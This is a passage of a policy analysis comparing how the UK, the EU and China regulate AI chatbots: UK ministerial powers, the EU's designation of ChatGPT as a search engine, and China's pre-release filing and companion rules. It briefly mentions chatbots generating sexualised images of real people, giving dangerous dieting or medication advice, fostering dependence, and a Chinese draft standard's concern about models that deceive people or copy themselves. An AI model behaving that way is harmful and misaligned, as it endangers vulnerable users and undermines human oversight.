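As of early December 2026, there is no sign that ministers have made regulations under section 216A or laid a draft before Parliament. The online safety minister put separate changes before Parliament in November. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) describes amendments to four existing codes and a new code on detecting illegal content. These apply to services that the Act already covers. One new measure is still relevant to a platform with a built-in image generator, because it recommends banning users who generate child abuse content as well as those who upload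 it.

If ministers have not laid draft regulations under section 216A before 31 December 2026, they must lay a progress report before Parliament by that date. The report does not have to commit them to a timetable, and the section does not require them to use the power at all.

Section 214A sets firmer deadlines. Ministers had three months to publish a timeline, which had to provide for the first regulations within a further year. They published it in June, so the first regulations are due by June 2027. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, promised these regulations, which cover social media, by the end of 2026, with the changes taking effect in spring 2027. DSIT's July document promised further regulations within a year, presumably including the chatbot rules. Until ministers make regulations under both powers, the scope of the Online Safety Act is the same for standalone Grok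 as it was in January.

### How much power should ministers have?

Lawyers call a power to change an Act of Parliament by regulation a Henry VIII power. Critics argued that the government's two proposals would weaken democratic scrutiny and give ministers too much power, according to Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms*.

The government responds in its memorandum that the technology changes quickly, that ministers need evidence before they can write detailed duties, and that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve draft regulations before they become law. Computing describes rule changes "without the need for full parliamentary approval", which is right only in the sense that regulations skip the stages of a bill. Without those stages, members can vote for or against a draft but normally cannot amend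 it, so a peer who objects to only one provision must accept or reject the whole draft.

Ministers cannot use section 216A to change the Act's definition of "harm", and section 214A lets them amend other Acts only as a consequence of the restrictions they impose. The memorandum refers to regulations "following a period of consultation", but section 216A does not require ministers to consult anyone. Adding that duty would have been a small concession, particularly since section 214A requires ministers to have regard to the responses to a consultation.

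Critics also object that Parliament never defined a chatbot. Section 216A does not use the word, and it leaves even the meaning of "AI-generated" to the regulations. On its face, the term "AI service" covers a bank's help assistant and a website that translates menus. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* expects the power to bring in a significantly wider range of chatbots, with the same 10% maximum fine. A company building an AI product today cannot know whether the regulations will cover that product.

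The vagueness is easier to justify here than usual. The Act missed standalone Grok because its definitions depended on particular product features, and a definition of "chatbot" could easily repeat the mistake by leaving out an image generator that never holds a conversation. A broad power makes sense if the regulations made under it are precise. Companies will have a stronger complaint if the draft regulations repeat the same broad definition without exemptions.

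### Legal advice that does harm

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who played a large part in passing the Online Safety Act, has objected that section 216A does not cover advice that is legal but harmful. She is correct, because the power can be used only in relation to illegal content or the use of AI for priority offences. When the fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot how to lose weight in secret, an answer that recommends skipping meals is dangerous for her but probably not criminal, so regulations under section 216A could not require the provider to prevent it.

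Section 214A partly addresses this problem because it covers harm of any kind to children. But it works by restricting children's access to a service or feature, and bad dieting advice is not a feature that a provider can switch off. Ministers could bar under-16s from general-purpose assistants altogether, but those children would also lose help with their homework. Ministers might instead restrict particular features, such as memory of earlier conversations or messages that urge a child to come back. Neither measure would improve the advice itself. Australia's 2025 codes address the same conversation more directly.

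Neither power gives adults such protection. If a chatbot encourages a 40-year-old man to stop taking his medication, he has no more protection than before unless the conversation involves a crime. A reasonable argument for leaving adults out is that Parliament dropped an earlier plan to regulate legal but harmful social media content for adults because many members feared for free speech, and an adult's private conversation with a chatbot is more sensitive than social media. But a chatbot's answers are the output of a company's product, and most people expect products to be reasonably safe whether or not a defect is a crime.

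### Do social media rules suit a chatbot?

The lawyer Lauro Fava has argued that rules written for social media fit chatbots poorly. Several of the duties that section 216A would let ministers copy do seem ill-suited to private conversations. Taking illegal content down quickly achieves little if only one person has seen it and can ask for more. A reporting button is little use when the only person who sees an illegal image is the one who requested it. The legal tests are also hard to apply, because many offences depend on what somebody intended and a chatbot's reply has no human author. Other duties transfer well. A provider can assess the risk that its model will produce illegal images, and reduce that risk before launch, at least as easily as a social network can predict what its users will post.

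The government accepts part of this criticism. In its memorandum, it acknowledges that chatbots function differently from search engines and social media, and gives this as a reason for "more tailored duties". Section 216A allows duties that are merely "similar" to the existing ones, and lets ministers change any provision of the Act that mentions bots or automated tools. How well the duties fit chatbots will therefore depend on regulations that the government has not yet published.

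It will also depend on how Ofcom reads them. On 3 November 2026, the people who designed the Act defended its approach but criticised its use before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, argued that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written, and that a general duty of care lasts longer. He also thought the Act already allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods, an academic who helped develop the duty-of-care model, observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically mentions.

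Woods's observation was not about chatbots, but it points to a risk with section 216A. If ministers only extend the existing duties and Ofcom again concentrates on what the text spells out, AI companies could have good complaint forms and age checks but face little pressure to change what their models produce. The regulations would be more effective if they expressly required providers to test a model for illegal output before release and after each major update.

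### Making an unsafe chatbot a crime

A rival proposal was to make it a criminal offence to supply an unsafe chatbot. One advantage is that an offence can apply from the day it comes into force, whereas section 216A cannot apply until regulations are made and, probably, Ofcom has issued a code. The threat of prosecution might also deter executives who would treat a fine as an expense.

It is hard to define when a chatbot is "unsafe", because it may answer the same question responsibly 999 times and dangerously once. A criminal court would need a rule for how many failures make the product unsafe, and prosecutors would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator can deal with this uncertainty more easily, because it can ask for the test results, require a better filter and check again in six months. The difficulty largely disappears for tools made specifically to produce illegal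 images, so the new offences covering such tools are easier to defend than an offence covering chatbots in general.

The Crime and Policing Act has nevertheless made it easier to prosecute companies. Since 29 June 2026, if a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their authority, the company commits it too. The company is not guilty, however, if all the conduct took place outside the UK and would not have been an offence had the conduct been the company's own. If a developer's managers and engineers all work in California, its liability would depend largely on whether Parliament had written the particular offence to apply abroad.

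## How did ChatGPT come to be regulated as a search engine in the EU?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), the first chatbot to receive that status. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web and OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI will now have the same class of duties as Google Search and Microsoft Bing. It is still unclear whether those duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search.

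### Where search engines fit in the DSA

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. It divides them into mere conduits (such as broadband providers), caching services (which keep temporary copies to speed up delivery) and hosting services (which store information at a user's request). An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the stored information available to the public. Every intermediary has basic duties, hosting services have more, and online platforms have more still. The heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that reach the 45 million threshold.

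The Act calls search engines intermediary services but does not assign them to any of the three kinds. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to list search engines separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final text left this out.

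Article 3(j) defines an online search engine. The service must meet three conditions:

1. It is an intermediary service.
2. It lets users search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language, with a query on any subject.
3. It returns results "in any format" in which the requested information can be found.

### Is a written answer a search result?

The Commission's best argument rests on the words "in any format". A written summary is a format, just as a list of links is, and Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries above their own links. Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, adopted two years after the DSA, describes a chatbot that searches the web, adds what it finds to its existing knowledge and generates a single answer as one way of providing a search engine. Recitals are explanatory passages before a law's articles, and one in a later law is good evidence of how legislators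 understood the term, although it cannot amend the DSA.

The requirement to search "in principle" all websites is also only a minor obstacle. ChatGPT relies on outside search providers and on crawlers that website owners can block, so its coverage has gaps. But Google's index also covers only a fraction of the web, and the words "in principle" allow for such gaps.

It is harder to say whether ChatGPT is an intermediary at all. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini points out that the law assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards content that others produce. Google shows users what other people have written, whereas ChatGPT writes the reply itself. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Jahangir, 2025) quotes the law professor Joan Barata, who doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the three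 kinds of intermediary and said that only some of its features could strictly count as search.

These objections are much weaker when ChatGPT searches the web, condenses five news articles and links to them. Google does roughly the same with its AI summaries, and it remains a search engine. But when ChatGPT answers from what the model learned in training, it consults no website. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even this counts as search, because a model's parameters store knowledge in a way that works like an index. That seems to stretch the definition too far, because the text requires a search of websites and their reading would make almost any general-purpose chatbot a search engine.

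No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for designation in February. The article relied partly on a December 2025 decision in which the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA and took a "functional approach" to the word "provider". The decision shows how the Commission reasons, but a court might not take the same approach to a different term. After the designation, Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, judged the classification defensible and thought its consequences would depend on how the Commission applied it.

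### Why not a platform?

The Commission could have considered the platform label instead. Paying users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to try. Lorente and Gardhouse argue convincingly that custom GPTs published this way are user content made available to the public. But the number of people who use custom GPTs is not public, so the Commission had no obvious figure to compare with the threshold.

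The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives another reason not to call ChatGPT a platform. Safe harbour protects platforms from liability for illegal content that users upload, provided they act once they know about it. The label might have implied that ChatGPT's replies were somebody else's content.

The label probably matters less for liability than that argument implies. The DSA's protection for hosting services covers information provided by a user, and a chatbot's user provides only the prompt. The search engine label also leaves open who is liable for a defamatory reply, because the Act does not specify which protection search engines have.

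### Ten months to a decision

OpenAI published its first qualifying figure on 22 October 2025, reporting that an average of 120.4 million people a month in the EU had used ChatGPT's search function over the six months to the end of September. The Commission replied that it was assessing the information. It aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The assessment took until the end of August, by which time OpenAI's declared figure had grown by almost a third.

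The first figure was already more than two and a half times the threshold, so the delay is hard to explain by the numbers. OpenAI's own DSA transparency reports had also treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Being classed as a search engine may also have commercial value. In July 2026 the Commission required Google to share search data with rivals under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies. Search Engine Journal reported that a chatbot that can search may claim a share of that data if it counts as a search engine under that law.

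The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". OpenAI's heavier duties will therefore begin more than fourteen months after it first reported enough users to trigger them. Press reports gave different dates for compliance. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gave the end of December.

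### What OpenAI must do

| Duty | Article | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 34 | Identify systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| Mitigation | 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| Independent audit | 37 | Pay an outside organisation to check compliance every year |
| Advertising repository | 39 | Publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows |
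| Data access | 40 | Give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks |

"Systemic risks" include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. Unlike the UK's new power over AI services, the list covers harm from legal content. If ChatGPT tends to give fifteen-year-olds dangerous dieting advice, OpenAI has to treat that as a risk to children even though the advice breaks no law. To establish a breach, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI had failed to assess the risk properly or to take adequate measures against it. A single bad reply would not be enough.

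OpenAI has some choice over those measures and could change the model, add a filter or alter the interface. Bassini suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger. Laureline Lemoine of AWO, a data rights consultancy, told Jahangir that OpenAI might have to test more extensively and tell users more about the accuracy of its answers. She also warned that companies that do not plan ahead may release new features more slowly in Europe.

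The audit and the data access rules address a weakness in Australia's transparency notices, where the regulator published the companies' answers without testing them. But the right to request data was designed around public posts. Any researcher who meets the Act's conditions can ask for data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, which includes millions of Reddit discussions but excludes most ChatGPT conversations because they are private.

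Vetted researchers can ask for more, and Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, raised the possibility that this could include training data or even model weights if they needed them to identify a systemic risk. OpenAI would almost certainly resist, and the Act lets a provider ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. Researchers might more realistically ask about how often the model's safeguards fail, or how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is already using the vetted-access route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

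The advertising repository had little relevance to ChatGPT until mid-2026. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. The DSA also requires very large services that use recommender systems to offer at least one version of each that is not based on profiling. Bassini asks when a chatbot counts as having a recommender system. If the term covers replies that ChatGPT adapts to a user's earlier conversations, OpenAI might have to offer a version without that personalisation.

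The Commission will supervise these duties together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, because OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland. If the Commission suspects a breach, it must send OpenAI preliminary findings and give the company a chance to reply. In a final decision, it can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Such investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to the February article in Verfassungsblog, and a frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period.

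### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

The European Commission described ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". This could mean that the new duties apply only to its search function, or that ChatGPT as a whole counts as a search engine, including conversations that don't use the web.

The difference affects a large share of ChatGPT use. ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries, according to a 2025 figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. In an example from The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Politico, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the designation, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. If the fifteen-year-old asks about losing weight and ChatGPT looks up health websites, both readings cover its reply. If it answers from its training, the narrow reading does not cover the reply, though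 she may not notice any difference.

Supporters of the narrow reading can point out that OpenAI's published EU user figures include only search, as a company spokesperson confirmed, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. They can also cite Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking functions but not its messaging. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said after the designation that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, fell outside the strongest obligations. She asked the Commission to clarify which rules cover those risks.

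The comparison with Snapchat has limits. A Snapchat user chooses whether to post publicly or send a private message, and the two functions work separately. ChatGPT can start a search in the middle of a conversation without the user requesting one, and the same model writes the reply whether or not it searches. OpenAI could divide its risk assessment between searches and other replies, but the division would change whenever the company adjusted how readily the model searches.

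Article 34 allows a reading between these two. It requires a provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems. Even if the designated service is only the search function, the model that writes its answers looks very much like a related system. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one too. This is compatible with the Commission's press release, which says the designation gives the Commission power to examine the functions behind the service "and, where applicable, any related system".

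The argument is stronger for the model than for chat. OpenAI cannot assess whether its search answers mislead voters without studying the model that writes them, and improvements to the model would often carry over to ordinary chat. But features found only in chat, such as a flirtatious voice or a message asking a user to come back, contribute little to the risks of search, so they are more likely to fall outside the rules unless the Commission adopts the broad reading.

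The full decision was not public in early September, so outside lawyers were working from a press release. The Commission's first formal request for information to OpenAI should reveal more. For example, if it asks how ChatGPT responds to lonely teenagers, that would show the Commission is not confining itself to search.

### How the AI Act treats a model inside a designated service

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under Recital 118 of that Act, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to AI models embedded in a designated platform or search engine. The corresponding AI Act duties are then presumed to be fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

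This could give OpenAI a reason to argue for a narrow reading of its designation when its DSA duties are at issue and a broad one when it wants to rely on the presumption, since both grow with the share of ChatGPT that the designation covers. The exception probably limits how much OpenAI would gain. According to The Next Web, the expert guidance on the AI Act concentrates on nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. A DSA assessment centred on illegal content, elections and children would leave much of that uncovered. In addition, a recital only helps to interpret the law, so OpenAI could not use it to set aside a clear duty in the articles.

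The two laws also apply at different stages. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), by Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, explains that the AI Act's duties apply to a model before anyone builds it into a product. A developer can reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages self-harm by testing the model with hostile prompts and training it to refuse. But the product may also need an on-screen warning, a way to interrupt the conversation or a link to emergency services, and testing the model alone would not reveal that these were missing.

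If the Commission adopts the narrow reading, risks from ordinary chat could fall outside both laws. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said that the AI Act guidance was "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, for example, may not be the kind of systemic risk the guidance covers, and under the narrow reading it would not be a search risk either.

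### Grok and the risk reports that left it out

The Commission's investigation into Grok also depends on what counts as part of a designated service. X has been a designated platform since 2023, so it already has the duties that OpenAI is about to take on. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform.

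X had already had several chances to assess the risks of Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". On child protection, the reports concentrated on age assurance and children's access to X, which would have done little to protect a child whose photograph someone else had altered.

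Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants and argued that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in either case. This argument is most persuasive for the Grok account that replied to users in public threads, and harder to apply to the standalone app, which people can use without visiting X. The EU therefore has a problem similar to the UK's. The Commission can act against X for integrating Grok, but Bassini and Palumbo doubt that the DSA necessarily allows it to act against Grok itself.

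A preliminary finding against Meta suggests how the Commission might treat the missing assessment. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission objected that Meta's risk reports had not sufficiently assessed specific tactics of scam advertisers, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures. Meta can still contest that finding. But if an incomplete analysis of a known risk can be a breach, a breach should be easier to prove when the assessment leaves out a whole image generator.

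The Grok case is still open. Vergnolle, also writing on 3 December, treated its outcome as undecided more than ten months after it began. At its usual pace, the Commission would decide between July 2027 and January 2028, but it can take longer. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements.

EU legislators have also banned nudify tools directly under the AI Act. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026 and applies whether or not a large platform has integrated the tool. Vergnolle questions whether adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The Grok case supports her concern about enforcement, but the DSA alone would not have covered a small nudify site with no public posts and far fewer than 45 million users.

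### Which chatbots could be next?

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". To qualify, a chatbot must be able to search the web and have enough EU users who count as search users. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can both search the web, so whether they qualify depends largely on how many such users they have. Google Search is already designated, and the designation covers its AI summaries as part of the service.

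The method of counting users could determine whether a chatbot close to the 45 million threshold crosses it. Article 3(q) counts people who submit a query and see information that the service has indexed and presented. OpenAI counted only users of ChatGPT search. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because the system determines when to search and any user may trigger a search. Since companies calculate and declare their own figures, a provider with 60 million users could stay below the threshold by counting only those whose questions led to a search. ChatGPT was so far above the threshold that the Commission did not have to resolve which method was right.

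Most companion apps do not search the web, so they would usually have to be regulated as something other than a search engine. A site where users create chatbot characters and publish them for others could be an online platform, by the same reasoning that applies to custom GPTs. It would face the heaviest duties only if it had 45 million users in the EU. A company that writes all its companion characters itself and keeps every conversation private would be neither a platform nor a search engine, however many users it had.

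The threshold has a practical justification, which is that a small company could not pay anything close to what compliance costs a large platform. Estimates for one large platform range from $150 million, from a research centre linked to the technology industry, to €260 million a year, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. But the number of search users is a poor measure of how capable or dangerous a model is. A frontier developer that sells its model only to other businesses has no search users of its own to declare. If a hundred companies build the model into apps with a million users each, the DSA counts each app separately, and none comes near the threshold of 45 million. A developer that publishes open-weight models and runs no service has nothing the Commission could designate, even if people across the EU use its models every day.

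## What happens when a content regulator must approve the model before release?

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials can test the product and keep it offline until they are satisfied. By 31 October 2026 they had accepted 1,245 generative AI services, according to the agency's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Regulators in Australia, the UK and the EU mostly act on products that people already use. Chinese officials act earlier, but their tests give most weight to political content.

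### From news feeds to chatbots

The filing system began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and online shops. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion had to report it after release, within ten working days. According to a survey of Chinese AI law by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, the same rules required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

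Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) recounts that face-swap videos had caught the public's attention some years earlier and led officials to consider the threat of deepfakes. The rules required providers to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity card, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. They also covered companies that supply the technology to others, so Baidu has one filing for its ERNIE chatbot and another for the version it sells to businesses.

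China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, hold AI service providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". Unlike under the UK Act, this responsibility applies whether or not a second user sees the output. If a chatbot gives the fifteen-year-old dangerous dieting advice in private, Chinese law treats the provider much like a publisher. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by training it further), and report the matter to the authorities.

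### Who has to file?

The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a vague phrase that officials read broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, is based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. It says the duty covers the usual public chatbots and image generators, including those that customers reach through a programming interface. Some products meant only for businesses may also have to file.

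An app that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a lighter registration with a local office. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps and features had registered this way. Apps already on the market must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so Chinese users can find out which model is behind an app. Australia's published findings on AI companions left out that information.

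The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months without filing it. A developer that publishes an open-weight model but runs no service also seems to have nothing to file under the Measures, though the 2023 rules on technology suppliers might cover it.

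### How filing works

Generative AI products need two filings, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. One is the older algorithm filing with the central agency, which is largely a formality. The other goes through the provincial office and is much harder. Bit Wise describes it roughly as follows:

1. The company submits a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
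2. It creates accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the agency hires outside testers.
3. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

The lawyers disagreed on some points, including whether provincial offices run tests or only forward the documents. Nobody outside the process knows exactly what officials ask the models, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content control was the top priority.

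Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The repeated test rounds support Sheehan, since a company that cannot launch without acceptance effectively needs a licence. A company cannot formally fail, but it may have to keep trying for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so researchers cannot calculate a rejection rate.

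The number of filed services grew from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert) to 748 a year later (MLex), and the agency added almost 500 more in the first ten months of 2026. Officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The shorter time could reflect better guidance for companies, less thorough testing or both.

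Oversight continues after launch. Officials can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how its algorithms work, and the provider must give them technical help.

### The pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how companies should prepare. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a category that combines subversion and harm to the national image with terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, privacy and likeness. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

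| What the company checks | Minimum check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample before collection and another after it | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of every listed risk |
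| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and refresh its question banks monthly. It must repeat its safety assessment after an important update to the model.

The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that avoids every question about Chinese history would fail, because it has to give answers that officials find acceptable.

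These figures give companies a numerical target, which Australia's "immaterial" test lacks. But the 90% mark applies to all the risks together. Only 20 of the 2,000 questions have to cover danger to people's physical or mental health, so a model could answer all 20 harmfully and still score 99%. The separate refusal test would not catch this, because it has to cover only the first two groups of risks. The standard is therefore much better at detecting a model that discusses separatism than one that gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice.

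Companies also write the questions and mark the answers themselves. Bit Wise pointed out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a study of the 2024 draft, that the draft did not require testers to try to trick the model. The final version suggests using questions that provoke bad output, but only as one possible technique during training. A company with lenient questions could score well, so the officials' own tests are the more important check.

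The standard is formally a recommendation, but developers would be unwise to ignore it. According to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, provincial offices often want higher scores than it specifies. NetEase advised preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%. But lawyers told Bit Wise that officials would struggle to enforce the requirements on tracing training data and respecting copyright. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, also thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

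The 31 risks listed in the final national standard do not include the dangers that most concern people who study frontier models. The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no tests for this. The draft national standard dropped the passage.

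### Labels on AI content

Separate rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI service providers must add a visible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one or suspect that AI made the content. The filing standard makes correct labelling part of the assessment, so officials can check it before launch.

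These rules depend on the provider's cooperation. If the man in the worked example makes his fake picture with an open-weight model at home, he can leave out both labels. The platform would then have to recognise the image by its appearance. A label would also do little to help his colleague, since a sexual picture marked as AI-generated can still humiliate her.

### Rules for AI companions

The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on human-like interactive services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other government departments on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an official at the agency said that users' emotional dependence was one of the growing risks and that the rules aimed to promote the sound development of these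 services.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. A provider must:

- assess safety and send a report to the provincial office before launching a companion or adding such a feature, and again at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users
- offer no virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and get a guardian's consent before offering other companions to children under 14
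- avoid encouraging dependence or damaging users' real relationships
- remind users after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without the chatbot trying to keep them talking
- intervene when a user's life appears to be at risk, and contact a guardian or emergency contact

App stores must check that an AI companion has completed its assessment before they list it. Fines are much smaller than Australia's, capped at 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) even when someone has been harmed. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a far greater threat to a large company than a fine.

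The December draft covered any product that simulated a human personality and engaged in emotional interaction. The final rules apply only if that interaction is "ongoing", and they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. This spares the makers of ordinary products a good deal of paperwork, but it makes the rules harder to apply to a general assistant that a teenager gradually comes to treat as a confidant. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the definitions and the unclear position of the companies involved. They also want a user's mental state to be considered when identifying who is vulnerable.

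Large companies reacted before the rules took effect. ByteDance announced that Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, would close its feature for building AI characters on 15 July, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen. Doubao directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), so ByteDance stayed in the companion business. Doubao's notice gave "product adjustment" as the reason for the closure. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought weak commercial prospects had also played a part, but the date makes the rules the most likely main cause.

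Some users objected to losing characters they had talked to for a long time. In the official *Science and Technology Daily*, Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an electronics industry institute, defended the rules as guardrails, not brakes, but accepted that compliance costs would rise in the short term (Cui, 2026). One of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like companion, so such products can still win approval.

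### What early approval adds

The strongest argument for approval before release is that a regulator can find a fault before it harms anyone. Before Grok's launch, an official with a test account could have asked it to undress a woman in a photograph, and refused approval until it stopped complying.

Approval also gives the regulator something to inspect, whereas eSafety had only the companion companies' own answers to go on. A Chinese provider must hand over its test questions and let officials try the product. It has a strong reason to cooperate because it cannot earn money from the public until officials accept its filing.

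How much harm this prevents is unknown. The agency publishes neither its test results nor the changes it demands. It also still does a lot of enforcement after release. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, it dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The number of non-compliant products is more than eleven times the number of filed services. Many of those products may never have gone through filing, in which case the figure mostly shows how many products bypass the system.

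### What it costs

The approval process takes time and limits the data companies can train on. Alibaba has asked for fewer controls on what goes into a model and more on what comes out. Bit Wise suggested that some developers might focus on business customers, or launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. The government accepts that the burden on companies matters. The Interim Measures commit it to "equal emphasis on development and security", and in August 2024 the head of the Cyberspace Administration promised to make filing cheaper.

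The greater harm is to the public, because the same procedure enforces censorship. China Media Project, a research group, describes filing as a laborious process that primarily tests whether a model is likely to violate the Chinese Communist Party's core values. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* argues that developers must in practice exclude politically sensitive material from training data and also block it in answers. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025), which drew partly on tests of Chinese language models, found that the Party was using AI to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance.

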